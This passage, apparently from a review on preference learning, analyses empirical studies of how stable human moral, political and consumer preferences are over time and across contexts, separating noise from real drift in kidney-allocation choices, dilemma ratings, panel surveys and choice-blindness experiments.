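| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Also simplify, but start from a more complex rule |
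| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Keep weighing many features in much the same way |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Keep weighing many features but change their relative importance |

People who gave stable answers did not necessarily have fixed preferences. Many of them moved towards a simpler rule, much as the gamblers in the repeated lottery experiments seemed to adopt cautious rules as they became more consistent. Keswani and colleagues suggest that people may have grown tired and stopped reading about the less important features, or may have worked out what they cared about as they went along. We cannot tell which happened from the choices alone, although most of us would want to disregard changes caused by tiredness and respect those that came from working out what mattered.

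The evidence that people in the last group revised their values is weaker than it looks. Keswani and colleagues measured revision by adding up the squared changes in each feature's weight from one session to the next. A running total of squares can never fall, so the upward trend they report in this group (a correlation of 0.74 with session number) was partly guaranteed. The group's total did rise faster than the others'. But 60 answers are few for estimating eight weights, and noisier answers make the estimates vary more between sessions even if the person's values stay fixed.

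The same problem affects an earlier comparison by Boerstler and colleagues. In their second study, models fitted to different sessions of the same person agreed on about 80% of all possible pairs, compared with 73% for models of different people. As a benchmark, they simulated someone who followed a fixed list of rules, and models of that person's sessions agreed on 89% of pairs. They took the gap between 80% and 89% as evidence that people change how they decide. But the simulated person never made an error. Someone with fixed values who made ordinary errors would also have scored below 89%, and the comparison does not show how far below.

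Elapsed time should be more informative, since noise alone should not make models from distant sessions agree less than models from neighbouring ones. Keswani and colleagues did find less agreement at longer intervals, though the relationship was weak. They call it a "modest positive correlation", but the coefficient is −0.12, and the negative sign fits their conclusion that models diverge over time. Even this small effect may not be drift. If people answer more noisily in the first session, while they are still learning the task, any model fitted to that session will agree poorly with all the others. For someone who attended five sessions, this would lower average agreement most at the longest interval, because the only comparison there includes the first session, while just one in four comparisons between neighbouring sessions does.

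Instability makes people harder to predict. Keswani and colleagues trained a neural network on part of each person's answers and tested it on the rest. Its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. They also trained GPT-2, an early language model, on everyone's answers together. Its gap was 5 points, but it made more errors for every group. Some of the extra error is unavoidable, because no model can correctly predict both answers when a person answers the same question in two ways.

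For the most unstable group, the networks' errors also tended to increase with the number of questions since training, as they would if people's preferences were drifting from those the network had learned. The increase was clear for networks trained on the first, third or fourth session. But a network trained on the fourth session could only be tested on the fifth, which took most people about 20 minutes, and a rise in errors over such a short time looks more like fatigue than a lasting change in values.

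### Dilemmas judged three times

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong gave people six sacrificial dilemmas, in which an agent can save several people by causing one death. In one, a surgeon could kill a healthy patient and use the organs to save five others. Participants rated whether the agent should act, from 1 ("definitely should") to 7 ("definitely should not"), with 4 for "neither". They judged the same dilemmas again 6 to 8 days later, and a third time after another 6 to 8 days. The third round helps to separate noise from drift. The researchers analysed answers from 288 people over the first two rounds and 241 over all three.

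Ratings correlated 0.66 on average between the first and second rounds, and 0.74 between the second and third. About half of the ratings changed from the first round to the second, and 14% crossed the midpoint, from "should" to "should not" or the reverse. *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (Rehren, 2020) found that answers to two general questionnaires about morality were about as unstable as judgments of artificial dilemmas like these, so the artificial scenarios probably don't explain the instability.

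Ratings that crossed the midpoint moved 3.6 points on average, out of a possible 6. If only weak judgments reversed, most reversals would be small, such as a move from 3 to 5. On the surgeon's dilemma, only 8% of ratings crossed, but they moved 4.6 points on average. Some participants may have misread the direction of the scale. Otherwise, either firm judgments reversed within a week or the ratings were so noisy that an extreme answer was a poor sign of firmness. One rating per round is not enough to tell which.

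Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong wanted to know whether people had changed their minds for reasons. If so, they argued, the changes should last. But people whose answers had crossed the midpoint between the first and second rounds had about five times the odds of crossing it again before the third, compared with everyone else. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong concluded that the changes generally did not persist.

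That comparison is with people who had not crossed before, so it doesn't show how many changes were undone. Combined with the overall rate of crossing, the odds imply that roughly a third of the people who crossed the midpoint crossed back a week later. Pure noise would produce a higher share. If someone answers "should" with a fixed probability p each time, the first two answers differ with probability 2p(1 − p). The answer changes and then changes back ("should, should not, should" or the opposite) with probability p(1 − p), so half of all changes would be reversed, whatever the value of p. The option of answering "neither" would lower that share somewhat. If all the changes had been lasting, people who had crossed should have crossed again about as rarely as anyone else, around one time in ten. A third is closer to what noise predicts, but some drift is still possible.

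Other evidence suggests that few of the changes followed from reasons. Although 46% of participants said they had thought about or discussed the dilemmas between rounds, only 16% said that this had changed their mind about any of them. These participants made 19% of the reversals between the first two rounds. People who scored higher on tests of open-minded or reflective thinking were not consistently more likely to revise their ratings. None of this is a strong test of reflection, because people are often wrong about why they changed an answer, and the researchers gave participants no arguments to consider.

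Noise explains most of these findings about as well as drift does. The kidney studies repeated pairs both within and between sessions, which could have helped separate noise from drift, but their stability scores combine the two kinds of repetition. Two weeks is also a short time for moral views to change.

### Close choices with a lot at stake

A moral choice, like a choice between gambles, can be close because little depends on it or because weighty considerations almost cancel out. Flanigan and Si (2026) call the first state *indifference* and the second *conflict* in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*. Most people would be indifferent about whether a runaway trolley hits a plastic bag or an old sandwich, but conflicted about whether it hits their mother or a thousand strangers.

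Flanigan and Si's model adds up the considerations in favour of each option separately, whereas a standard random utility model keeps only the difference. Suppose the case for patient A has a strength of 0.45 and the case for patient B has a strength of 0.40. In another choice, the case for A has a strength of 0.05 and there is no case for B. The margin is 0.05 in both choices, but the total is 0.85 in the first and 0.05 in the second. They classify a choice as indifferent when this total falls below a threshold, and as conflicted when the total is high but the margin is small relative to it.

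People usually feel conflicted about close choices between kidney patients. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) drew on interviews with 20 members of the public who talked through such choices. When Flanigan and Si reanalysed the transcripts, they found signs of indecision, such as going back and forth or expressing discomfort, in 18 of the 20. One participant had to choose between a patient who had a dependent and would live 10 more years and a patient who had no dependents and would live 20. The participant worried about the difference between "leaving a child and leaving a young adult", and added, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision."

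Boerstler and colleagues point out that the patients care about the outcome even when the person choosing is indifferent. A preference that matters little to the chooser may still decide who gets a kidney.

People may also choose consistently based on a difference they consider too small to decide the matter. *Indecision Modeling* (McElfresh, Chan and colleagues, 2020) describes two patients who are identical except that one has three alcoholic drinks a week and the other has four. When people had to choose, they gave the kidney to the lighter drinker by a very large margin. When they could also flip a coin, most preferred to do so. Their preference for the lighter drinker resembles the preference for a chance of £16 over an equal chance of £15, except that many people thought it wrong to act on the difference in drinking.

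People who lean towards one patient can still ask for a coin flip because they do not want to decide on that basis. In an experiment with 15 pairs of patients, McElfresh and colleagues let 62 people choose a coin flip and made another 60 choose a patient. The first group used the coin for 30% of their answers. Assuming the two groups were otherwise alike, about 71% of the answers that would have been coin flips went to the more popular patient when people had to choose. People with no preference would have split these answers evenly.

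Conflict can also make a preference more vulnerable to drift, even when the margin is the same. Suppose the strength of every consideration in the two choices above, which both have a margin of 0.05, drifts independently by a random amount with a standard deviation of 10% of its size. The margin in the conflicted choice then typically moves by 0.06, and the preference reverses about one time in five. The margin in the other choice typically moves by only 0.005, and the preference almost never reverses. A large margin between two strong considerations could therefore be less secure than a smaller margin with nothing on the other side. Consistent with this, Keswani and colleagues found that, at the same margin, people who spread their attention over more features gave less stable answers. Stability was about 8 percentage points lower for someone who weighed four features equally than for someone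 who weighed two. However, noisy answers can also make a person appear to use more features than they do.

People can also give stable answers while feeling conflicted. A person who dreads choosing between two patients may settle every hard case by a simple rule, such as favouring whoever has children. Flanigan and Si simulated people who resolved their conflicts by following their most important priority. A learning program that treated the answers as ordinary preferences overestimated the weight of that priority in 38 of 40 runs. The real participants who relied increasingly on one feature may have been doing something similar. Among participants who finished all five sessions, those with the most stable answers tended to report that more features mattered to them than their choices suggested. The statistical evidence for this is borderline, but it is a reason to ask people what they were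 weighing before concluding from their choices that they cared about only one feature.

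## Political and moral attitudes measured weeks to years apart

In 1956, 1958 and 1960, interviewers asked the same sample of Americans the same questions about government policy, and many people changed sides from one interview to the next. Philip Converse (1964), in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, concluded that many of them had no opinion and had in effect answered at random each time. Political scientists now call such answers *non-attitudes*.

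Converse tested a model in which some people hold real opinions that never change and everyone else answers at random. Under this model, only random answerers switch sides between the first and second interviews, so the switchers' second answers should not correlate with their third. People who answered the same way twice should be a mixture of those with real opinions and random answerers who happened to repeat themselves. The model predicted the correlations almost perfectly on a question about whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business. On the other questions, it came close enough to suggest that real change played only a minor part.

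### Random answers or vague questions

In 1975, the political scientist Christopher Achen replied to Converse that vague questions would produce unstable answers even from people with real opinions. In random utility terms, Converse's random answerers have a margin of zero, while Achen's respondents have a real margin and a large noise σ.

The two accounts are hard to tell apart because they can predict the same level of agreement between interviews. Suppose half the public holds fixed opinions, divided evenly between two sides, and the other half picks a side at random each time. Then 75% of people will give the same answer in any two interviews. Now suppose everybody has a lasting opinion, again divided evenly, with a margin of 1.05σ, about the same as in the contested choices between kidney patients. Each person then picks their own side 85% of the time, which also leads 75% of people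 to give the same answer in any two interviews.

A third interview can't distinguish the two versions. In both, people who switched sides between the first two interviews are equally likely to give either answer in the third, and 83% of those who gave the same answer twice will give it again. As with the sacrificial dilemmas, if answers change only through noise, half of the people who switch will switch back, whatever their margins are. Converse's success with the power and housing question is therefore good evidence that few people drifted, but not that the switchers lacked opinions. A fourth interview could distinguish the versions. Among people who had given the same answer three times, 90% would repeat it if half the public were answering at random, compared with 85% if everybody had a noisy opinion.

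Achen blamed the questions for the error in people's answers, partly because education and interest in politics explained little of it. If uninformed respondents had caused the error, education and interest should have explained more of it.

### Separating error from change with three waves

Three waves can, however, separate noise from drift, because error affects each answer once, however long the gap between interviews, whereas drift accumulates. Let ρ be the *reliability* of a question, meaning the share of the variation in answers that reflects real differences between people. Let s₁₂ be the correlation between people's underlying opinions in the first and second waves, and s₂₃ the correlation between the second and third. If new changes of opinion are unrelated to earlier ones, the correlations between the recorded answers are

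r₁₂ = ρ s₁₂

r₂₃ = ρ s₂₃

r₁₃ = ρ s₁₂ s₂₃.

Multiplying the first two equations and dividing by the third gives ρ = r₁₂r₂₃/r₁₃. Dividing the third equation by the second gives s₁₂ = r₁₃/r₂₃, and dividing it by the first gives s₂₃ = r₁₃/r₁₂.

With only two waves, a correlation of 0.5 between answers could mean that the answers are very noisy or that attitudes changed a great deal. If neighbouring waves in a three-wave study correlate at 0.5, the correlation between the first and third waves distinguishes these explanations.

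| Correlation between first and third waves | Reliability of the question | Stability of opinions between neighbouring waves |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

In the first row, the correlation is no lower over the longer gap, so all the inconsistency is due to error. In the last row, the correlation halves with each step, so the inconsistency comes entirely from changes in opinion. When Achen corrected the panel's correlations for error, he found that the underlying opinions were very stable.

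The method assumes that the question is equally reliable in every wave and that errors in different waves are independent. If people remember their last answer and repeat it, answers in neighbouring waves match more closely than the opinions do, and the method overstates drift. It understates drift if people change their minds and then change back, because it counts the temporary change as error. It also misses any change that shifts everyone equally, since correlations depend only on people's relative positions.

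Applying the method separately to people with strong and weak opinions would directly test whether strong preferences last longer, but the studies of attitude strength below measured attitudes only twice.

### Which kinds of strength resemble a margin

Psychologists define an attitude as a person's overall evaluation of something, such as a politician, a brand of coffee or a law. In their handbook chapter *Attitudes*, Tormala and Rucker (2025) define a strong attitude as one that lasts and affects what people think and do. They treat properties such as certainty as predictors of strength, and find that these properties correlate only modestly with one another and do not reflect a single underlying quantity.

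*Extremity*, the distance between an attitude and neutrality, is the closest of these to the preference margin Δ, with neutrality as the second option. *Certainty*, or confidence in the attitude, is closer to Δ/σ. Psychologists divide certainty into clarity (knowing what one's attitude is) and correctness (believing it is the right attitude to have). Poor clarity resembles a large σ, but nothing in a random utility model corresponds to correctness.

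The other main properties resemble a margin less. *Importance* is how much a person cares, and people can care a great deal about a choice and still find it close, as many did when choosing between kidney patients. *Ambivalence* means having both positive and negative reactions. It often goes with a small margin, but someone with strong reactions on both sides may still lean further than someone with one mild reaction. *Moral conviction* is the sense that an attitude rests on one's beliefs about right and wrong, and it concerns the reason for a preference and not its size. Two people may dislike eating meat equally, one because of how farms treat animals and the other because of the taste. (Some people go further and call a value absolute, but a moral conviction may still allow trade-offs.)

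Tormala and Rucker describe an experiment in which the psychologist John Bassili asked people about employment quotas, pornography laws and hate speech, then raised a point against whatever they had answered. The more extreme their original attitudes were, the less they adjusted them. This is stronger evidence than a lower rate of reversals would have been, because the shape of the choice curve alone could produce fewer reversals.

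### Six precautions against COVID-19

Conner, Wilding and Norman (2022), in *Testing predictors of attitude strength as determinants of attitude stability*, compared eight predictors of attitude stability in the same people. Starting in December 2020, they surveyed 477 British adults about six precautions against COVID-19, such as wearing a face covering and regularly cleaning surfaces. Participants rated each precaution on six scales, including useless to useful and unpleasant to pleasant, and again a month later. A third survey, another month later, measured only behaviour. For each precaution, the researchers combined four measures of how much a person's ratings had changed and used the median to divide attitudes into more and less stable.

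The table gives the odds ratio for each predictor, first alone and then with the other seven included. An odds ratio of 1.43 means that each additional point on the scale multiplies the odds of a more stable attitude by 1.43, which would raise a 50% chance to 59%. A ratio below 1 means that a higher score makes a stable attitude less likely.

| Predictor | What it measures | Alone | With the others |
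|---|---|---|---|
| Importance | How much the person cares about the precaution | 2.08 | 1.43 |
| Moral basis | Whether it is morally the right thing to do | 2.09 | 1.24 |
| Certainty | Confidence in one's thoughts and feelings about it | 2.25 | 1.23 |
| Subjective knowledge | How much the person claims to know about the reasons for it | 1.78 | 1.17 |
| Felt ambivalence | Feeling conflicted about it | 0.64 | 0.82 |
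| Inconsistency | Size of the gap between thoughts (useful) and feelings (unpleasant) | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Potential ambivalence | Whether thoughts and feelings fall on opposite sides of neutral | 0.25 | 0.77 (not significant) |
| Elaboration | How much thought the person has given to it | 1.03 (not significant) | 0.98 (not significant) |

Six predictors survived the joint test, and importance had the largest effect. Conner and colleagues concluded that importance was the best predictor of a strong attitude. But they left the attitude score out of this test, although it correlated more closely with stability (0.49) than importance did (0.42). Most people favoured the precautions, with an average rating of 6.1 out of 7, so in this sample a more favourable attitude was nearly always a more extreme one. The attitude score also correlated closely with importance (0.78), so some of the apparent effect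 of importance may be due to extremity, which is the closest thing in the study to a margin.

The scale may also have made extreme attitudes look too stable. Someone whose enthusiasm for face coverings is well above the level needed to mark 7 will mark 7 both times, even if it has weakened a little, while someone at 5 can move in either direction.

How much thought people said they had given to a precaution barely predicted whether their attitude would last. This is some evidence against the idea that reflection makes preferences settle, though a single question about past thinking is a crude measure. Some people may think hard about a precaution because they are sure it matters, and others because they can't make up their minds. If attitudes last in the first group but change in the second, the two effects could cancel out.

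### Attitudes with a moral basis

Five longitudinal studies tested whether attitudes last longer when people see a moral basis for them. Altogether, 1,395 American students and online workers reported their attitudes towards some of 19 topics, ranging from coffee and Walmart to gun control and same-sex marriage. They answered again after an average of 4.5 days to two months, depending on the study.

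People's second ratings followed their first more closely when they saw a strong moral basis for the attitude. If two people's first ratings were one point apart, their second ratings were on average 0.85 points apart when the moral basis was strong (one standard deviation above average) and 0.73 points apart when it was weak (one standard deviation below). This difference accounts for about 2% of the variation in later attitudes. It was clear for Donald Trump and same-sex marriage but reversed for coffee and recycling. The effect was no larger for topics that most people considered moral, so stability seems to depend on whether the individual sees the question as moral.

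The effect remained statistically significant in four of the five studies after the researchers controlled for certainty, ambivalence and, in three of those four, importance. In the other study, on alcohol, it weakened (p = 0.09). Certainty separately predicted stability in the same four studies. Unlike in the COVID-19 survey, attitudes that people rated as more important were *less* stable in two studies after the researchers controlled for the other properties. These properties overlap so much that the apparent effect of one depends heavily on which others are in the analysis, so this evidence is a poor basis for ranking them.

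The analysis did not control for how extreme the attitudes were, which could explain much of the result. Because of regression to the mean, people whose first ratings differed will, on average, give second ratings that are closer together, even if noise is the only thing that changes. This shrinkage is smaller when people's real attitudes are more spread out. If measurement error were the same for all attitudes, but real attitudes with a strong moral basis were spread 45% more widely, noise would produce figures of 0.85 and 0.73 even if nobody changed their mind.

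The timing also suggests that much of the inconsistency was noise. For attitudes with a weak moral basis, the figure was 0.65 in the study with an average gap of 4.5 days and 0.67 in the study with a gap of 58 days. If the attitudes had drifted, the figure should have been lower after the longer gap. The comparison is rough, because one study covered five topics, including gambling and the police, and the other covered only alcohol.

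One of the studies also tested whether moral attitudes seem more stable only because people interpret the topic the same way each time. Everyone read a description of affirmative action, marijuana legalisation and same-sex marriage before the first survey, and some read it again before the second. Rereading it did not change the effect of moral basis on stability. Vague questions, which Achen blamed for unstable answers, therefore do not seem to explain why moral attitudes are more stable, at least on these three topics.

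### Being sure of mixed feelings

In *The Interactive Effects of Ambivalence and Certainty on Political Opinion Stability*, Luttrell, Petty and Briñol (2020) found that people who were more certain of their opinions were more likely to keep them, but mainly when their reactions to the issue were not mixed. They analysed a 1999 telephone survey in which registered voters in Florida described themselves as pro-choice, pro-life or neutral on abortion, or said that they didn't know. Interviewers repeated the question about four months later. Of the 418 people who answered both times, 25% gave a different answer, although only 10% switched between pro-choice and pro-life.

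Voters who started in the middle were the most likely to change their answer. Of the 41 who first answered "neutral" or "don't know", 31 (76%) gave a different answer the second time, and 26 of those took a side. Among the 377 who began as pro-choice or pro-life, 19% changed. This fits the hypothesis that weak preferences are less stable, but random error in the answers would produce the same pattern, since a small error is enough to move someone out of a narrow middle category.

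The voters also rated how far they agreed that their views on abortion were "absolutely correct" and that they sometimes had mixed feelings and beliefs about abortion. Among people whose feelings were not very mixed, each point of certainty on a five-point scale reduced the odds of a changed answer by about 31%. Among people with very mixed feelings, each point raised the odds by about 13%, but this estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from no effect (p = 0.33). The effect of certainty depended significantly on how mixed people's feelings were (interaction of 0.15 on the log-odds scale, p = 0.01). In three earlier studies of students, on organic food, alcohol and the politician Mitt Romney, Luttrell and colleagues found clearer evidence that, among people with mixed reactions, those who were more certain changed more.

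They explain this by what comes to mind when someone answers. A voter may believe both that abortion gives women control over their bodies and that it denies the unborn a right to life. A news report may bring the first thought to mind in February, and a conversation with a friend the second in June. A confident person trusts whichever thought is present and answers accordingly. This voter can be decisive every time and still inconsistent, like the academic adviser who picks whichever meeting place is nearest to where she is teaching.

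Feeling *torn* about abortion also predicted changed answers, but it did not alter the effect of certainty. Having reactions on both sides seems to be what matters, whether or not the conflict is unpleasant. A system that used people's confidence to measure their margins would therefore make its worst mistakes about people who are confident but see merit in both sides.

Luttrell and colleagues had only one question about abortion in each interview, so they could not separate lasting change from measurement error. In the student studies, which used several questions, the pattern remained after they controlled for measurement error. Even so, a voter whose answers change because they alternate between two lasting considerations may not have drifted.

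### Persuasion that reaches strong attitudes

The passage of time is a mild test of stability, and some strong attitudes that pass it may still change in response to an argument. *Attitude Strength* (2023), a review of research since the mid-1990s, notes that psychologists used to assume that nearly every persuasion technique works better on weak attitudes. More recent research suggests that some techniques may work better on strong ones.

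Tormala and Rucker describe several experiments that show how this could happen. In one, researchers gave people information about a new department store, independently varied how mixed the information was and how certain people felt about their attitudes, and then presented a message challenging those attitudes. Greater certainty made people more resistant to the message when the information had pointed mostly one way, as expected, but less resistant when it had been mixed. This experiment is better evidence than the Florida survey that certainty itself can reduce resistance to persuasion, because it varied certainty directly.

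A message may also work because it appeals to the same kind of reason that supports the attitude. Researchers showed people a message against recycling that emphasised either moral harm or practical problems such as cost. People who favoured recycling on moral grounds found the moral message more persuasive, while those who favoured it for practical reasons responded more to the practical one. This shows that moral arguments move moral attitudes further than practical arguments do, but not that moral attitudes move further than weaker ones. It also suggests that how well a moral attitude resists one kind of argument is a poor guide to how well it will resist another.

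Extreme attitudes can be fragile if nobody has ever challenged them. In the 1960s, the psychologist William McGuire studied beliefs that almost everyone endorses strongly, such as that people should brush their teeth every day. Arguments against these beliefs were unexpectedly effective, apparently because people had no practice in defending them. McGuire had some people read and refute arguments against a belief, while others only listed reasons in its favour. When he attacked the belief two days later, the first group held on to it better. Two equally strong attitudes may therefore differ in how well they survive reflection, depending on whether the people who hold them have already heard the other side. A single message in a laboratory is also a much weaker challenge than several days of organised discussion.

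How an attitude became extreme can also affect its stability. People who have just made a difficult choice often rate the chosen option more highly than people whose choice was easy. Yet Tormala and Rucker report that these inflated ratings often collapse after even slight negative feedback. A value learner that collected ratings just after a hard choice might record a large margin even though the choice itself had shown a small one.

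Strong behaviour can be equally misleading. According to *Attitude Strength*, people whose weak attitudes make them uncomfortable sometimes act more extremely to restore their sense of certainty. Someone who argues loudly for a cause may be trying to settle their own doubts, and an observer who judged by the effort would mistake a weak attitude for a strong one.

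## Whether context moves close choices more than clear ones

The order of two questions or an extra item on a menu can change what people choose, even though neither gives them a reason to change their minds, as an argument would. One would expect such influences to sway mostly people who hardly care either way. A random utility model predicts the same thing, but only because of the shape of the choice curve.

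In the earlier example, a wording that pushed every margin 0.5σ towards option B cut the share choosing A from 60% to 40% at a margin of 0.25σ, but only from 98% to 93% at 2σ. A push of this size lowers the share most at a margin of 0.25σ, because it moves the margin to the same distance on the other side of zero. Reversing the 2σ preference would take more than four such pushes towards B.

To test whether clear choices resist context beyond this, an experimenter can convert the shares before and after the push into margins and subtract. Other measures, such as odds, can mislead. In the example, the same push cuts the odds of choosing A by a factor of 2.2 for the weak preference and 3.1 for the strong one, which could suggest that the strong preference moved further.

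### An inferior offer of petrol

In the *attraction effect*, adding an option that is plainly worse than one of the others makes people more likely to choose the one it resembles. In *Fast, Then Slow*, Gaudeul and Crosetto (2023) tested whether the effect survives when people have time to reconsider. They gave 111 people in Grenoble a budget to buy three litres of petrol and let them keep what they didn't spend. Each offer showed a quantity and a price, but not the price per litre. Two of the offers, the target and the competitor, came in different sizes and were hard to compare. The third was a decoy, the same size as the target but more expensive.

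Participants had 20 seconds on each screen and could change their choice as often as they liked. The computer then drew one of those seconds at random, and the offer selected at that second counted. If the participant had not selected anything by then, the computer picked an offer at random, possibly the decoy. This gave participants a reason to choose something quickly and improve on it later, and it let the experimenters watch each person move from a hasty answer to a considered one.

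People first clicked after about five seconds on average. The target's lead over the competitor soon peaked at about 25 percentage points, then shrank to almost nothing by the end. Most of the decline came from people revising their choices, though some came from slower participants, who were less affected by the decoy. In a second experiment with 198 people, nearly all of them non-students, the effect fell to about a third of its peak.

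The competitor cost between 85% and 115% as much per litre as the target. To separate the decoy's influence from that of price, Gaudeul and Crosetto compared the target's share when it was, say, 15% cheaper with the competitor's share when the competitor was 15% cheaper. The attraction effect rose and fell whenever the prices differed. It remained large only when they were equal, the case most earlier experiments studied. Those experiments may therefore have made the effect look more durable than it is in ordinary choices.

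This fits the prediction that context matters most when the margin is near zero, but a fixed push is probably not the reason. Gaudeul and Crosetto suggest that people discard the decoy when they make their first choice and then compare the two remaining offers. They have a reason to switch if the other offer is cheaper, but not if the two cost the same. On this account, reflection removes the push instead of leaving it in place to be outweighed by a large margin. People's first answers favoured the target even when the prices were unequal.

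The best option was also easy to find on reflection here, because working out the price per litre identifies it. Gaudeul and Crosetto limit their conclusions to tasks with an objectively best answer, and moral and philosophical judgments can't be resolved by a calculation like this.

### Cases that come after other cases

Philosophers often test a theory against people's reactions to an imaginary case. In one, a falling rock rewires a man's brain so that he is always right about the temperature, but he has no idea that this has happened. He comes to believe, correctly, that his room is 71 degrees. Philosophers ask people whether he knows that it is 71 degrees.

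In an experiment reported in *On intuitional stability* (2010), the philosopher and psychologist Jennifer Wright asked people whether a man in a borderline case had knowledge. Fifty-five percent said yes if they had just read about someone who plainly lacked knowledge, a man with a "special feeling" about a coin toss. Only 40% said yes if they had just read about someone who plainly had it, a chemist who had learned from a scientific journal that two cleaning products make a poisonous gas. Wright also asked people how confident they were in each answer. She argued that judgments about particular cases are often stable, and that people are partly aware of which of their own judgments are stable. If so, we could use people's confidence to help identify which judgments to distrust.

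But an experiment can miss an order effect on a clear case. The fall from 55% to 40% corresponds to a push of about 0.4σ. The same push would lower agreement with a clearer case from 95% to about 90%, and an experiment would need more than 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that drop. Wright's second study had 30 people for each order of the moral cases, according to *The (un)reliability of moral judgments*, an online review of order experiments.

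The order effect on the temperature case is in doubt. Three later experiments tested it on a total of 2,921 people. In one, 57% said the man knew the temperature after reading about the coin toss, compared with 39% of those who read only his case. The other two found no significant effect of the coin-toss case, and reading a clear case of knowledge first made little or no difference in any of the three. So people's judgments about a close case don't always change with what they read before it.

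Order effects on moral dilemmas are better established. The online review covers 16 comparisons and finds signs that researchers selectively published positive results, but its author still thinks the effect is real. The rough pattern in the review is that order changes judgments about marginal cases but not about some others.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, ran a much larger test with 497 people who had graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each participant read two dilemmas in which a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people. One was always Switch, in which someone can divert the boxcar onto a side track, where it will kill one person. The other was either Push, in which someone can shove a hiker with a heavy backpack into the boxcar's path, or Drop, in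 which someone can pull a lever that drops a person into its path. Participants saw the two dilemmas in random order and rated each action from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad), with 4 as neutral.

| Dilemma | Average rating | Rating when seen first | Rating when seen second | Shift in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 3.7 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 1.0 |
| Drop | 4.5 | 4.8 | 4.3 | 0.5 |
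| Push | 5.3 | 5.5 | 5.2 | 0.3 |

The dilemma with the average rating closest to neutral moved most, and the one furthest from neutral moved least. The shape of the choice curve can't explain this difference, because these are ratings, not choices. An effect of fixed size would have moved all three ratings by about the same number of points. This is some evidence that context has a weaker effect on clear judgments, and doesn't just fail to reverse them.

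This comparison covers only three dilemmas, and distance from neutral doesn't fully explain the results. Drop is almost as close to neutral as Switch (0.5 points away compared with 0.3), but its ratings moved half as far. People also judged Switch after a harsher case and the other two after a milder one. Someone who has just condemned pushing the hiker may feel obliged to judge the switch more strictly, while approving of the switch may do little to make the push seem acceptable. An average near 4 can also come from people who firmly disagree with one another, as with the contested pairs of kidney patients.

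Philosophers were about as susceptible to order as everyone else. The experiment detected no difference between the groups, although it had a 95% chance of detecting even a small one in the ratings. Slowing people down didn't help either. Half of the participants had to wait 15 seconds before answering and were told to think of arguments on both sides and imagine other versions of the case. They took about twice as long as the rest (a median of 98 seconds compared with 49 on the first dilemma), but order affected their answers just as much.

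The results for philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion about such dilemmas fit the hypothesis less well. About 40% of the philosophers said this, and the order of the dilemmas affected their judgments at least as much as their colleagues'. Among professors who specialised in ethics, 26% gave both dilemmas the same rating when Switch came first and 56% did when it came second. Schwitzgebel and Cushman warn against reading much into comparisons between such small groups, which could have missed a modest benefit of having a stable opinion. Still, the comparisons provide no evidence that people can reliably report being immune to order effects.

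This conflicts less with Wright's conclusion than it seems to, because Wright asked whether people can tell which of their judgments are firm, while the philosophers reported whether they had a settled view of a whole topic. A philosopher may have defended the same principle for 20 years and still find Switch a close call when asked to rate it.

A strong enough context effect can also outweigh a fairly large margin. The same participants chose between two programmes for a disease expected to kill 800 people. One would save 200 for certain, and the other had a one-in-four chance of saving everybody. When the description gave the number who would "die" instead of the number who would "be saved", the share choosing the gamble rose from 32% to 79% among philosophers and from 43% to 83% among the others. If a single choice curve describes the philosophers, the wording shifted their choices by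 about 1.3σ. A shift that large would cut a 98% majority to 77%.

### Defending an answer one did not give

Psychologists at Lund University in Sweden asked people to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces, then used a card trick to hand them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. Most people didn't notice the swap and gave reasons for the choice. Some of these reasons mentioned features, such as earrings, that only the rejected face had. The researchers call this *choice blindness*. *Preference Change through Choice* (Johansson, Hall and Chater, 2011) reports that shoppers who tasted jams and smelled teas detected no more than a third of the swaps. Even when cinnamon-apple jam was swapped for bitter grapefruit, they noticed less than half the time.

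The swaps also affected later choices. When people saw the same pairs of faces again, they chose the same face as before in 93% of the normal trials but only 56% of the swapped ones. If every pair had the same margin, 93% agreement would imply a margin of about 1.8σ, and the false feedback would have to shift it by about 1.6σ to lower agreement to 56%. Without a swap, people repeated these choices more reliably than the contested choices between kidney patients, so the preferences were not weak in the sense of being inconsistent. Yet one misleading photograph lowered agreement almost to chance. Choice frequency may be a poor guide here, as with the lottery prizes of £16 and £15, because people can see which face they like better without caring much about it.

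Political opinions should be a harder test. A few weeks before Sweden's 2010 election, the Lund group asked people in the street how they intended to vote and had them rate their agreement with 12 statements on issues that divided the left and right coalitions. An experimenter then secretly replaced their answers with a set that favoured the other side. Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013) report in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* that participants detected no more than 22% of the altered answers. According to Johansson and colleagues, after participants explained their supposed views and saw the total score, 10% switched their voting intention to the other coalition and another 22% became undecided.

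The clearest evidence on strength comes from Argentina. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017) found that people's confidence and their level of agreement with a statement distinguished answers that were easy to manipulate from answers that were very hard to manipulate. This supports the hypothesis, but an extreme answer may have to move further along the scale to reach the other side, which makes the alteration easier to spot. Voting intentions did not change. Participants were also less confident in altered answers than in genuine ones, even when they had not noticed the alteration, so their original opinions seem to have kept some influence.

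Whether people object may also depend on how plausible a mistake seems. In *Depolarizing American voters*, participants corrected 12% of the altered answers in an experiment on paper and 41% in one on a computer. The researchers suggest this may be because people don't expect a paper questionnaire to change within seconds, so participants who saw unfamiliar answers on paper concluded that they must have meant them. Those in the second experiment could suspect a computer fault. If this explanation is right, the correction rate partly measures trust in the equipment, and a value learner could not infer the strength of a preference from a person's failure to object.

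People can keep their original preference even when they fail to notice that their answer was swapped. *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* reports an experiment in which people gave sympathy ratings and then saw altered ones. The vast majority could afterwards give ratings consistent with their original choice, and those who had missed the alteration did this as well as those who had noticed it. Some people who defend an altered answer may therefore be going along with what they were shown while still holding their original view.

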